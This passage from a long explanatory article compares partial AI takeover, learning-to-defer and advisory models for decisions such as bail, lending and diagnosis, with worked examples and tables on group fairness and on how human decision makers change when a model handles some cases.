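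The law resembles a partial takeover in which a rule releases people according to the charge. About 63% of the cases Rambachan studied from the busiest judges did not involve a felony charge, so many of the unnecessary detentions in those cases probably could not happen today. The cases judges still decide are more serious. Judges' private information may be more or less valuable in those cases, and Rambachan and Ludwig leave open how far their findings apply after the reform. The finding that at least 5 of 25 judges made systematic mistakes is evidence about how people decide, but it does not estimate how many of New York's judges make such mistakes now.

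Judges also have better advice than they used to. Shortly before the reform, the city introduced a new risk score. According to the city's Criminal Justice Agency (CJA), its developers based it on more than 1.6 million arrests and designed it partly to reduce racial disparities. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, by the Data Collaborative for Justice, covers 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023, and the score recommended release without bail in 88% of them. A new study would have to show that letting a model take over some decisions improves on judges who have already seen the score's recommendation.

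Neither change has ended unequal treatment. Michael Rempel, director of the Data Collaborative for Justice, says in Davis Vanguard's *Racial Disparities Persist in New York’s Bail System Despite Reform Efforts* (2026) that "troubling and unjustifiable racial disparities remain".

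## How does this differ from a model that defers to the person?

In Rambachan's partial takeover, the model decided the cases of defendants at the extremes and the judge kept the uncertain middle. Computer scientists have studied a similar split since the 1950s, but they start with a model that decides every case and ask which cases it should defer to a person.

### From rejecting to deferring

The older approach, learning to reject, charges the model a fixed penalty for every case it passes. Let γ be the penalty and let s, as before, be 1 if the model passes a case and 0 if it decides. Training minimises the sum, over all cases, of

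(1 − s) × (the model's loss) + s × γ.

If the penalty for a mistake is 1 and γ is 0.2, the model should pass every case it has more than a 20% chance of getting wrong. The formula does not depend on who receives the case.

Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed penalty with the loss that results from the person's own decision:

(1 − s) × (the model's loss) + s × (the person's loss + γ).

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives the best rule for a model that is already trained, which is to pass a case to the person if the model's expected loss exceeds the person's by at least γ. Here γ accounts only for the person's time, and it can be zero. Suppose a model often misses melanomas that have no pigment. Learning to reject would pass them to a doctor. If the doctor misses them even more often, learning to defer leaves them with the model,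 despite its uncertainty, and passes on cases of the diseases the doctor diagnoses well.

Learning to reject is the special case in which the person is equally unreliable on everything. If the person's loss is the same number, a, on every case, then passing them a case always gives a loss of a + γ. That is a fixed penalty, so the two formulas match. The assumption of equal unreliability is clearly false for a loan officer whose mistakes fall mainly on qualified women.

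To make the combined decisions fairer, Madras and colleagues added a term α × D to the loss. D is the average of two differences between the groups, one in false negative rates and one in false positive rates. The first difference equals the gap in true positive rates, so D measures the departure from equalized odds. A larger α gives up more accuracy for fairness. The one-line proof does not cover this term, but in their tests, a model trained as if the person were always right had almost exactly the same trade-off between accuracy and fairness as a rejecting model.

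The models were trained in two ways. In the simpler version, the model gives each case a score from 0 to 1 and passes on cases that score in a middle band, whose limits are set separately for each group. In the other version, a neural network uses the whole file to determine when to pass.

### Tests with three simulated people

Madras and colleagues tried this on two data sets. COMPAS contains records of 11,027 criminal defendants, and the task was to predict who would reoffend, with race as the protected characteristic. The Heritage Health data cover 66,813 patients, and the task was to predict whether a patient had any illness in an index related to the risk of death, with being over 70 as the protected characteristic.

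In these tests, neural networks stood in for people and received a piece of information the model lacked. For COMPAS, this was whether the defendant later reoffended violently, and for Heritage Health, the patient's main condition. The simulated person was wrong on 24% of the COMPAS cases and 16% of the health cases, compared with 29% and 21% for an ordinary model.

When the person was accurate but trained without regard to fairness, deferring models traded off accuracy and fairness better than rejecting models did. Most of the improvement was in fairness, since the person was already accurate.

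Madras and colleagues reversed the sign of the fairness term for the highly biased person, so that training rewarded a larger difference between the groups. The deferring models usually passed fewer than 20% of cases to this person, and they passed the two groups' cases at different rates to counteract the bias. The rejecting models passed as many cases as before, because their training did not take the person into account.

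The inconsistent person gave the wrong answer for 30% of defendants of below-average age, or of male patients. This made the person less accurate overall than the model. The deferring models passed the person fewer of the cases from that group and more of the others. The best of them were more accurate than either the person or the model alone, which is called complementarity. They also had the highest accuracy on their worst-served subgroup, so the overall improvement did not come from making less accurate decisions about that subgroup.

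These tests favoured deferral. For defendants who reoffended violently, the simulated person's private information revealed the true label, since anyone who reoffended violently had reoffended. A real judge has a hint at best. The inconsistent person's weakness depended on age or sex, which were both in the file, so the model could learn to avoid it, but real people's weaknesses may depend on things nobody records. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) also report, in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, that later researchers showed the method's loss to be inconsistent, meaning that minimising it need not produce the best rule for passing cases to the person, even with unlimited data.

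### Passing uncertain cases to a biased person

Passing cases to a person based only on the model's confidence remains common because it is easy. In fraud detection, for example, analysts review the few purchases the model is least sure about (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, 2022).

To see how this can go wrong, suppose a lender has 100 male and 100 female applicants, and half of each group would repay. In this example, everyone with a career break is a woman, and the lender's model was trained on few such people. The loan officer is good at telling which applicants with a recent default have recovered, but distrusts career breaks.

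| Applicants | Number | Would repay | Of these, the officer approves | The model's decision | The model's confidence | Mistakes by the model | Mistakes by the officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, steady work | 50 | 45 | 43 | Approve | 90% | 5 | 4 |
| Men, recent default | 50 | 5 | 4 | Refuse | 90% | 5 | 2 |
| Women, steady work | 20 | 18 | 17 | Approve | 90% | 2 | 1 |
| Women, career break | 40 | 28 | 8 | Approve | 70% | 12 | 22 |
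| Women, recent default | 40 | 4 | 3 | Refuse | 90% | 4 | 2 |

If the model passes every case on which it is less than 80% sure to the officer, the officer receives only the women with career breaks, who are the only applicants the officer gets wrong more often than the model does. A takeover with one rule instead approves applicants with a career break and no recent default, and leaves the rest to the officer.

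| Who decides | Qualified men approved | Qualified women approved | Gap | Mistakes out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The officer alone | 94% | 56% | 38 points | 31 |
| The model alone | 90% | 92% | 2 points | 28 |
| The model, passing cases when less than 80% sure | 90% | 52% | 38 points | 38 |
| The officer, with a rule for career breaks | 94% | 96% | 2 points | 21 |

Deferring by confidence leads to more mistakes than the officer or the model would make alone, and it leaves the gap as wide as when the officer decides alone. The rule closes most of the gap by approving 20 more women who would repay, along with 10 more who would not. The lender gains if a bad loan costs less than twice as much as a missed good one.

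A model that had learned to defer would split the cases exactly as the rule does. It would compare the last two columns of the first table, keep the women with career breaks and pass everyone else to the officer, so deferral itself is not the problem here. Both methods would need true labels for women the officer refused, and AuFair would also need candidate rules that cover those women.

A model can also be confident but wrong on the cases it keeps. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied models that answer only when they are confident enough. They used five image and text datasets in which a misleading clue often appears with the right answer. In chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around the lung often have a tube to drain it, so a model can learn to detect the tube. It then misses patients who have fluid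 but no tube, the ones who may still need a diagnosis.

As the models answered fewer cases, their average accuracy rose on all five data sets, but accuracy for the worst-served group rose less or not at all. In one task, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another. When they answered only the half of cases they were most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. On photographs of celebrities, accuracy for the worst-served group fell.

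Dropping uncertain answers can lower a model's accuracy. Suppose a model is right about 60 people in a group of 100 and wrong about 40, but is unsure about 40 of its right answers and only 10 of its wrong ones. If it skips the 50 cases it is unsure about, 20 right answers and 30 wrong ones remain, so its accuracy drops from 60% to 40%. Jones and colleagues found many such confident mistakes in the groups where models did worst. When they trained models to be about equally accurate for every group before skipping any cases, answering fewer cases improved accuracy for all groups. This training requires knowing which group each person belongs to.

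Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, found the same problem in American income data. When a model abstained on the fifth of cases it was least sure about, the true positive rates for white men and Black women differed by 40 points on the remaining cases, a larger gap than when the model decided every case. Their method reduced the largest difference between groups to 20 points, while accuracy fell from 83% to 80%.

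The method passes predictions that look unfair to a reviewer, even if the model is sure of them. Readable rules first pick out subgroups at risk of unfair predictions, such as Black women in their thirties who work in management. The method then compares each person in the subgroup with the ten most similar white men and the ten most similar people from other groups. The reviewer sees the rule and the comparison, and may find that the white men work longer hours or that the groups differ only in race and sex. If a prediction looks unfair and the model is also unsure of it, the method reverses it. The reported results cover only the cases the model keeps. Lenders and colleagues did not test what reviewers do with the cases they receive, and a biased reviewer could undo the improvement.

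Models that defer when their confidence is low do not always pass one group's cases to a person more often than another's. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), models that predicted students' answers passed on about 20% of cases. The rate was 19–22% for each gender, but it rose with age, from 15–18% in the younger school years to 22–29% in the older ones. Cases with rare outcomes are more likely to be passed on. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that models passing on about 10% of all chest X-rays passed on 38–48% of those showing a collapsed lung. If few members of a group have the favourable true label in the data, the person may end up deciding most of those members' cases.

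### Putting fairness limits on deferral

Some methods let the user set a maximum gap instead of choosing a weight like α. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, worked out the best possible rule under such a limit, for demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds. With equal opportunity, it amounts to giving each option a score and choosing the highest. For a loan applicant, the scores are:

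- refuse: the chance that the applicant would not repay
- approve: (1 + λ) × the chance that the applicant would repay
- pass: the chance that the officer is right + λ × the chance that the applicant would repay and the officer approves

The number λ is positive for the group whose true positive rate needs to rise and negative for the other group. It is zero if the limit has no effect.

Suppose a woman has a 60% chance of repaying, and the officer approves half of the women like her who would repay and none of those who would not. The officer is right about 70% of such women. Without a limit, passing her case to the officer scores 0.70 and approving her scores 0.60, so the officer decides. With a limit that makes λ equal to 0.5, approving scores 0.90 and passing scores 0.85. The model then approves her even though the officer is more accurate, because the officer turns away half of the women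 like her who would repay.

This solution has two familiar drawbacks. Because λ is negative for men, the method can also narrow the gap by approving fewer of the men who deserve it. Finding the best rule that always treats identical files alike can also be computationally intractable, so Charusaie and Samadi make some decisions partly at random, as Hardt and colleagues did. In tests on COMPAS and income data, their method stayed closer to the fairness limits than the methods they compared it with.

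*Who Should Predict?* (2023) offers equal error rates across groups as an optional constraint, along with a cap on the share of cases the model may pass to the person. Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, object that the method of Madras and colleagues requires each patient's group during use, which hospitals may not record. They train a separate model for each group and another that uses only the image to choose among those models and the doctor. Group membership is then needed only for training and for checking results. AuFair falls in between, because it requires an applicant's group only if a rule mentions it, as the rule about wives does.

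Such methods seem to be a minority, although nobody appears to have counted them. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024) selected 53 papers on learning to defer for their survey, *AI, Meet Human*. Pesenti and colleagues' list of recent research directions includes several experts, several tasks at once, robustness, passing on decisions that the model cannot explain, and practical applications, but not fairness between groups. The objective that Soen and colleagues (2026) use penalizes mistakes and consulting an expert, but has no fairness term. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) mentions unequal errors across subgroups only as a risk of deferral in general. The field's founding paper had fairness in its title, but Zhang and colleagues write that researchers have largely studied fairness and cooperation between people and models separately.

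### Several people with different biases

Most organisations have more than one person a model could pass a case to, and their biases may differ. In *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021) trained a model that combines its own answer with those of the available people in a vote, weighted separately for each case. They also built two fairer versions. The balanced version counts both groups equally in training, whatever their sizes. The minimax version minimises the loss of the worse-off group. They proved that with two groups, the best minimax solution never has a larger difference in loss between them than the best ordinary solution.

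The task was to recognise offensive posts on Twitter, and the two groups were posts in African-American English and all others. In the first experiment, 15 of 20 simulated people were biased against African-American English and 5 were biased the other way. Keswani and colleagues then recruited 170 real people online to label 1,471 posts, and each post received about ten labels. The table shows the accuracy of the final decisions.

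| Version | Simulated people: African-American English | Simulated people: other posts | Real people: African-American English | Real people: other posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 96% | 86% | 80% | 76% |
| Ordinary | 97% | 89% | 83% | 87% |
| Balanced | 98% | 92% | 81% | 87% |
| Minimax | 97% | 98% | 83% | 87% |

With simulated people, the minimax version reduced the difference between the groups from 8 points to 1. Adding real people made the decisions more accurate for both groups, but the difference stayed at 4 points and switched from favouring African-American English to disfavouring it.

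The real people did have biases that a model could use to choose whom to defer to. Of the 170, 75 were more accurate on posts in African-American English, by 7.1 points on average, and 92 were more accurate on other posts, by 8.5 points. But each had labelled only 50 to 100 posts, which Keswani and colleagues suspect was too few for the model to learn whose judgement to rely on for which posts. When they limited the number of people consulted on each post, it took about 60 people to match the model alone, which is more than any bank or court could afford.

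In a court, choosing the judge based on the case would have another drawback. It would end the near-random assignment that allowed Rambachan to measure judges' mistakes.

### The same decisions from different starting points

The same expression describes both arrangements, so a developer can rewrite any partial takeover as deferral and any deferral as a takeover, although the "rule" may then be a neural network that nobody can read. Punzi and colleagues therefore group together all systems in which either the model or the person decides each case.

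The effect on the gap is therefore the same too, and c × (m − p) still gives the change in a group's true positive rate compared with the person alone. A developer who starts from a model will more naturally compare the result with the model alone. If the model passes a share d of the deserving members, the change is

d × (p − m),

with both approval rates measured on the passed cases. In the lending example, the model passes 28 of the 50 qualified women, so d is 0.56. The officer approves 8 of the 28 and the model would have approved them all, so the women's rate falls by 0.56 × (1 − 0.29), or 40 points, from 92% to 52%.

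What differs is how people build and run the two arrangements. The table compares AuFair with the method of Madras and colleagues.

| | Partial takeover (AuFair) | Deferral (Madras and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Default decider | The person | The model |
| True labels for training | As many as the label budget allows | One for every training case |
| The person's decisions for training | One for every past case | One for every training case |
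| What determines who decides | Rules with up to three conditions | A band of scores or a neural network |
| Fairness | A separate aim, with a choice of compromises | A weighted term in the loss |
| Limit on the model's share | None | None, but γ can limit the person's share |

The default matters most when something unexpected happens. Suppose the lender starts to receive applications from people who earn their living through delivery apps. Under the rules, these applications go to the officer unless a broad rule happens to cover them. A deferral model scores them like any others and passes them to the officer only if it has learned to, and its confidence may be misplaced, as Jones and colleagues found. The default also matters when the model or the officer is unavailable. If the lender switches the rules off, the officer decides every case again. If the officer is ill, a deferral model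 may have to decide the cases it was trained to pass on. Leitão and colleagues point out that its training did not require it to decide those cases well.

The two arrangements differ less in the labels they need than their experiments suggest. Madras and colleagues used a true label for each of 7,718 defendants and 46,769 patients, while Wang and Saar-Tsechansky reported good results with about 313 labels. But that is too few to measure the gap reliably under either arrangement, and selective labels are a problem for both.

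The person's own decisions are easier to obtain in a takeover. An officer who has always decided every application leaves a complete record, while a company that already uses a model has human decisions only for the cases the model passed to a person, which are not typical of the rest. Leitão and colleagues consider this a basic obstacle to learning to defer. Alves and colleagues reduced this obstacle for teams by training on one person's decision per case instead of everyone's. In simulations with nine artificial fraud analysts, their method reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average.

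A takeover has the same problem once it is in use. The officer no longer decides the cases the rules cover, so the lender cannot tell whether the officer has become fairer and the rules are now unnecessary. Sending the officer a small random sample of the covered cases would let the lender check, but it would expose some applicants to the old bias.

The other differences come from designers' choices. AuFair's rules are readable and the neural networks of Madras and colleagues are not, but Lenders and colleagues showed that a deferral system can also give a readable reason for passing a case to a person. Both approaches can also address fairness. AuFair offers the user a range of compromises, and Madras and colleagues obtained a similar range by training models with many different weights. A lender with a good deferral model and a fairness limit would gain little by calling it a takeover.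 For a lender whose officer decides everything today, readable rules are the smaller and more reversible step.

How much the person still decides depends more on the situation than on whether the model defers or takes over. With a highly biased person, the deferring models usually decided over 80% of cases. A model that takes over could decide just as many, because AuFair has no limit on coverage and its rule sets tend to grow. Under either arrangement, the person no longer sees a typical mix of cases, but every calculation so far has assumed that they decide as before. Pesenti and colleagues found that a lopsided mix can make people less accurate.

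## Does the person keep deciding in the same way?

AuFair estimates the effect of a takeover from old records, changing only the decisions its rules would cover. The estimate is right only if the officer still decides the remaining applications as before once the rules are in use. This assumption is built into the notation h(x), in which a decision depends only on the case x. Deferral methods usually make the same assumption.

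The assumption that the officer keeps deciding in the same way can fail for several reasons. The rules change the number and mix of cases the officer sees. The officer knows that a model is handling some cases and may lose practice with them. People also change over time for unrelated reasons. Nobody appears to have studied these effects under partial takeover. The evidence comes from deferral, advice and ordinary work, so its relevance to takeover is an inference.

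### How large a shift would undo the correction?

In the lender's example, the rule approves all 30 of the qualified women it covers, and the officer approves 48 of the other 70. Suppose the officer's approval rate for those 70 changes by s. The full change in the women's true positive rate is then

c × (m − p) + (1 − c) × s.

The first part is the 18-point correction from before. In the second part, 1 − c is 0.70, so the women's rate falls by 0.7 points for each point the officer's rate falls. The table is based on the assumption that the officer still approves 80% of qualified men.

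| Fall in the officer's approval rate for uncovered qualified women | Qualified women approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 2 points |
| 5 points | 74.5% | 5.5 points |
| 10 points | 71% | 9 points |
| 20 points | 64% | 16 points |
| 26 points | 60% | 20 points |

A fall of 10 points undoes more than a third of the correction, and a fall of about 26 points undoes all of it.

The gap changes much less if the officer becomes stricter with men and women equally than if the change is larger for one group. If the officer's approval rate falls by 10 points for qualified applicants of both sexes, 70% of qualified men and 71% of qualified women get loans. The gap is then 1 point in favour of women, although the officer turns away 17 more people who would have repaid.

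### A lopsided mix of cases

Pesenti and colleagues tested whether deferral makes the mix of cases passed to people lopsided, and how a lopsided mix affects those people. They trained three deferral methods to pass on about 10% of cases, and made one class increasingly rare in the training data. With photographs of galaxies, that class's share of the passed cases rose from about half to about 90% under two methods, and from 46% to 67% under the third. With a set of tweets, it rose to about 90% under all three.

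They then recruited 300 people online and kept the 226 who had not repeatedly left the browser tab. A deferral method passed 150 galaxies on to each participant, who labeled them "smooth" or "non-smooth" without learning which answers were right. Half of the galaxies shown to one group were smooth, compared with 90% for the second group and 10% for the third.

Participants who saw an even mix of smooth and non-smooth galaxies were right 75% of the time, compared with 65% and 66% for the other two groups. Those groups' extra mistakes were all on the more common class. Participants correctly classified 79% of the smooth galaxies when these were rare, 72% when they made up half of the images, and 62% when they made up 90%. The pattern was the same for non-smooth galaxies.

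The three groups were about equally accurate when both classes count equally, so the uneven mix didn't make people worse at telling galaxies apart. It did make them give the rarer answer too often. Based on the published averages, when 90% of the galaxies were smooth, participants answered "smooth" only about 57% of the time. That figure would have been about 67% if they had judged each galaxy as the group with the even mix did.

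Pesenti and colleagues considered two explanations. The prevalence effect is that people overlook things they seldom see, and researchers have found it in airport security and breast cancer screening. It predicts more mistakes on the rare class, but the opposite happened. The test-taker's effect is that students who have answered "A" several times in a row start to doubt themselves and switch to "B", because they expect the right answers to vary. This second effect fits the results better.

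An exploratory analysis also gave some support to the test-taker's effect. In the lopsided groups, participants who changed their answer after a long run of identical ones were more often wrong than those who changed after a short run. Some of this pattern would appear even if nobody noticed the runs, which weakens the evidence. When 90% of the galaxies are smooth, a long run is usually a run of "smooth", and the change that ends it is to "non-smooth", which is usually wrong.

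The lender's rule would change the mix much less. If 200 women apply and half are qualified, the qualified share of those who reach the officer falls only from 50% to 44%. Rules that took most of the easy approvals could leave the officer with a much smaller share of qualified applicants, but it's hard to predict how the officer would respond. The galaxy study suggests that an officer who expected a fair number of qualified applicants might approve too many, while the screening research suggests that the officer would miss the few qualified ones.

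### One decision affects the next

A person's decision can depend on the previous case even when no model is involved. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) analysed 150,357 decisions by 357 American asylum judges, whose courts assign cases at random. On average, judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case. Among judges who did not grant or refuse nearly everyone, the effect was 3.3 points when the two cases were on the same day and of the same type. Among these cases, it was about three times as strong when both applicants had the same nationality.

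Loan officers in India behaved similarly in an experiment in which they reviewed real files in random order. When pay was flat, earlier decisions changed up to 9% of those made by officers with moderate approval rates. Paying more for accuracy weakened the effect. Chen and colleagues think the most likely cause is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a streak is due to end, although they could not rule out that a strong case makes the next one look worse.

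When the model takes over some cases, it changes which decision comes before each remaining one. This should have only a small effect on averages. For example, an officer might be 3.3 percentage points less likely to approve an application straight after approving another. If the share of applications that came straight after an approval then fell by 10 percentage points, the officer's approval rate would rise by about a third of a point.

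The risk would be greater if officers counted the model's approvals as their own. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) mentions research on hiring in which people graded a candidate more harshly to make up for generous grades they had given earlier. An officer who knows that a rule has already approved 40 women might be stricter with the other women, and a one-sided shift like that would reopen the gap. This is speculation, but a lender could check for it.

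*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, by Raji and Liu, presents a causal model in which the probability that a judge follows a recommendation they disagree with depends on earlier cases. This probability can rise with the share of cases in which the judge has seen recommendations, fall as the judge sees more "high risk" warnings, or fall as the judge sees the recommending model make more mistakes.

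In the first version, J can be written as

b + a × (share of earlier cases with a recommendation).

Suppose b is 0.3 and a is 0.4, and following every recommendation would raise the detention rate by 20 points. A judge who sees recommendations in every case follows 70% of those they disagree with, so detention rises by 14 points. If an experiment shows recommendations in a random half of cases, J is 0.5, the judge follows 50% of those they disagree with, and the measured effect is 10 points. The experiment underestimates the effect of full adoption because the cases without recommendations change how the judge responds in the others. The standard check of shuffling the order of the cases can't detect this, since the share with recommendations stays at one half.

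Raji and Liu simulated this with data from a real trial in Wisconsin. For some groups of defendants, the estimated effect changed by up to a factor of ten depending on how the recommendations were divided among the simulated judges. The simulated judges behaved as the model assumes, so we don't know whether real judges would.

Officers have no recommendations to follow under takeover, but a pilot could mislead a lender in the same way. If the rules applied to a random half of each officer's applications, the lender would learn how officers behave when the model decides half of the covered cases, not all of them. A better pilot would apply the rules to every application handled by some officers and to none handled by the others.

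### Knowing that a model has passed on a case

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) examines whether people who know that a model has withheld its prediction decide as they would without a model. In the study, 259 American clinicians assessed written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of these, and each disease has its own treatment.

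Every clinician treated three patients without a model and then six with one. One group of 125 clinicians saw all of the model's predictions. For the other 134, the system hid the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed the message "the model defers to you". These clinicians had to confirm they understood that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the disease.

The table compares decisions about the diseases for which the system would hide the prediction.

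| | No model | All predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions stopped clinicians from giving extra unneeded treatments, but they still missed 42% of needed ones, compared with 31% without a model. The increase in missed treatments was 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and 2 points among those who had, although that comparison was exploratory. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the disease was absent. Alternatively, the predictions they could still see may have drawn their attention to the other diseases.

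The cases without a model always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the difference. Also, the study tested a form of advice in which the clinician saw only some of the predictions about a patient, whereas under takeover the officer sees none. The officer still knows that no rule applied, and could count that against the applicant if most rules approve people. If the officer's approval rate for qualified women not covered by a rule fell by 11 points, as much as missed treatments rose, the lender's gap would widen from 2 points to almost 10.

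### Workload and lost practice

A model that takes over some cases should leave the person less tired, unless the employer fills the time with more work. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a deferral method that accounts for fatigue. It treats the person's accuracy as rising while they warm up and then falling with each further case the model passes to them. In one example curve for a session of 100 cases, accuracy is about 89% after 30 cases, 73% after 50 and 53% after 80. The method therefore saves the person for the cases where they help most.

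FALCON was more accurate than existing deferral methods on four sets of images, but the people were simulated. Their accuracy depended only on how many cases they had handled. Real people may also tire faster if a model takes the easy cases and leaves them the hard ones.

Evidence on lost practice comes from colonoscopy, where a model advises doctors by marking possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors. Before their clinics introduced such a model, the doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the model. The study compared two three-month periods, so a change in patients could also explain the fall.

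*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used a model, and found no such loss. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using the model and 27.2% after, and the inexperienced doctors did not get significantly worse. But the margin of error for the experienced doctors allows for a loss of about 5 percentage points.

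Those doctors still did every examination themselves. A loan officer would stop deciding the applications covered by the model's rules but keep practising on the rest, so lost practice would matter most if the lender switched the rules off.

### When the person changes anyway

People's accuracy also varies for reasons unrelated to a model taking over some of their decisions. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 83% of healthy mammograms in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. The paper's deferral method learns how a person's accuracy usually changes during a session and adjusts to whether their recent answers were right. It sends the person more cases when they are doing well.

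Tests of this method used image-labelling data from three real people whose accuracy had drifted. When simulated people followed the same accuracy curves, the method made the combined decisions 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than a deferral method that ignores time. Replaying the three people's actual answers gave similar gains, although the smallest could have been due to chance. Most of the benefit came from using the usual pattern of accuracy over time, since removing the information about recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. That information was more useful when the person departed from the pattern.

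*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers a harder version of the problem, in which experts are not always available and their accuracy can drift between perfect and random. Like the other two methods, its algorithm adapts to changes in accuracy. The lender's problem, however, is a change in how an officer treats deserving women, and the gap could widen even if the officer's accuracy stayed the same.

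Mou and colleagues point out that a model learns whether a person is right only from the cases it passes to that person. If it rarely passes any, it can't detect that the person's accuracy has recovered. A takeover leaves the lender better informed, because the officer still decides every application the model doesn't cover, but selective labels remain a problem.

### Detecting a shift and retraining the rules

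The easiest check is to compare each officer's approval rates before and after the takeover for men and women whose applications the rules don't cover. The lender can calculate the "before" rates from earlier records by leaving out the applications that the rules would have covered. This check doesn't need true labels. To tell an effect of the takeover from ordinary drift or a change in applicants, the lender can compare these officers with others who work without the rules.

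The weakness of this check is that it mixes deserving and undeserving applicants. In the lender's example, 160 of every 200 women reach the officer, who approves 66 of them, or 41%. If the approval rate for the qualified women among them falls by 10 points, the overall rate falls only to 37%. The number of applicants needed in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

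7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

By this calculation, using the unrounded rates, the lender would need about 1,950 women in each period for a fall from 41% to 37%. With true labels, it could look at qualified women alone, whose approval rate falls from 69% to 59%, and would need only 360 of them in each period. Because 44% of the uncovered women are qualified, it would have to label about 820 randomly chosen women from after the takeover to find 360 qualified ones, and another 820 from before it unless it already had those labels.

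Retraining the rules would take more work. Wang and Saar-Tsechansky describe no way to update a rule set, so the lender would have to run the search again. Its old true labels would still be correct, and the lender could use them to measure how often each rule is right. But the officer decided those applications before changing, so the lender would also need true labels for recent applications to learn how the officer now treats applicants the rules don't cover.

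On the Adult dataset, about 3,100 labels were enough to measure the gap reasonably well. If the lender retrained every three months and needed that many new labels each time, it would buy about 12,500 a year, not counting any for validation. Labels bought for monitoring could count towards that total. New rules would also change the officer's mix of cases again, so the lender would have to repeat the check after each retraining.

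## Would a model that only advises do as well?

A lender could show the rules' answers to the officer as advice instead of letting the rules make any decisions. The officer would still see every application and could reject the rules' correct answers as well as their wrong ones.

When the model is more accurate than the officer, advice can work better than a takeover only if the officer and the model together do better than either alone, which is called complementarity. This requires them to make mistakes on different cases, and someone has to know which of them to trust in each case.

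Suppose a rule covers 100 applications, of which the officer would decide 70 correctly and the model 90. If their mistakes are unrelated, the officer would be right on 7 of the 10 applications the model gets wrong, so someone who always knew whom to trust would get 97 right. But if the officer also got all 10 wrong, consulting the officer could not raise the total above the model's 90.

A real officer doesn't always know when to trust the model over their own judgment. If officers accept, at random, half of the advice that contradicts their decisions, they correct 13.5 mistakes on average and add 3.5 new ones. That makes 80% of the final decisions right, compared with 90% when the model takes over.

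In general, let M be the share of cases that only the model gets right and P the share that only the person gets right. Let g be how often the person accepts good contrary advice, and b how often they accept bad contrary advice. Then

final accuracy = the person's accuracy + g × M − b × P.

A takeover has the same effect as setting g and b to 1. Advice therefore beats it only if

(1 − b) × P > (1 − g) × M,

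which means that the person prevents more mistakes by rejecting bad advice than they cause by rejecting good advice. In the example, even an officer who rejects all the bad advice must accept more than 74% of the good advice to beat the takeover.

Advice can work better than a takeover when the officer has information the model lacks. Suppose the model decides 90 of 100 applications correctly, and its 10 mistakes all concern applicants whose files are misleading, such as a shop owner who has just lost the lease. The officer learns this in the interview, rejects the model's advice on all 10 and decides them correctly. Without advice, the officer would get 60 of the other 90 right. If the officer accepts the model's advice on 80% of the 30 they would otherwise get wrong, 94 decisions are right, compared with 90 under a takeover. If the officer accepts it on only half of those 30, 85 decisions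 are right and the takeover is still better.

But a takeover doesn't have to lose all of the officer's private information. If the misleading files all belonged to shop owners, the rule could leave those cases to the officer. Advice works better when nothing in the file shows which cases the officer will know more about.

### An adviser built from rules

Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang introduced TeamRules, the advisory counterpart of AuFair, in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*. Its rules apply in the same order as AuFair's, but it also predicts whether the person will accept contrary advice and adds a penalty for every disagreement.

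Advice from a model has a reconciliation cost, which is the time and effort a person spends choosing between their own judgement and advice that contradicts it. Experts who face too many disagreements may start to ignore the model. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) compares the problem to having two radiologists read every image, which improves accuracy but has not spread widely in the United States because it is expensive.

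To predict acceptance, TeamRules relies on earlier findings that people are less likely to accept contrary advice when they are confident in their own decision. The person first decides some practice cases, rates their confidence in each decision, and accepts or rejects contrary advice. A model learns from these responses to estimate q, the probability that the person would accept contrary advice on a given case.

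The search for rules then minimises the sum, over all training cases, of

q × (1 if the recommendation is wrong) + α × (1 if it contradicts the person).

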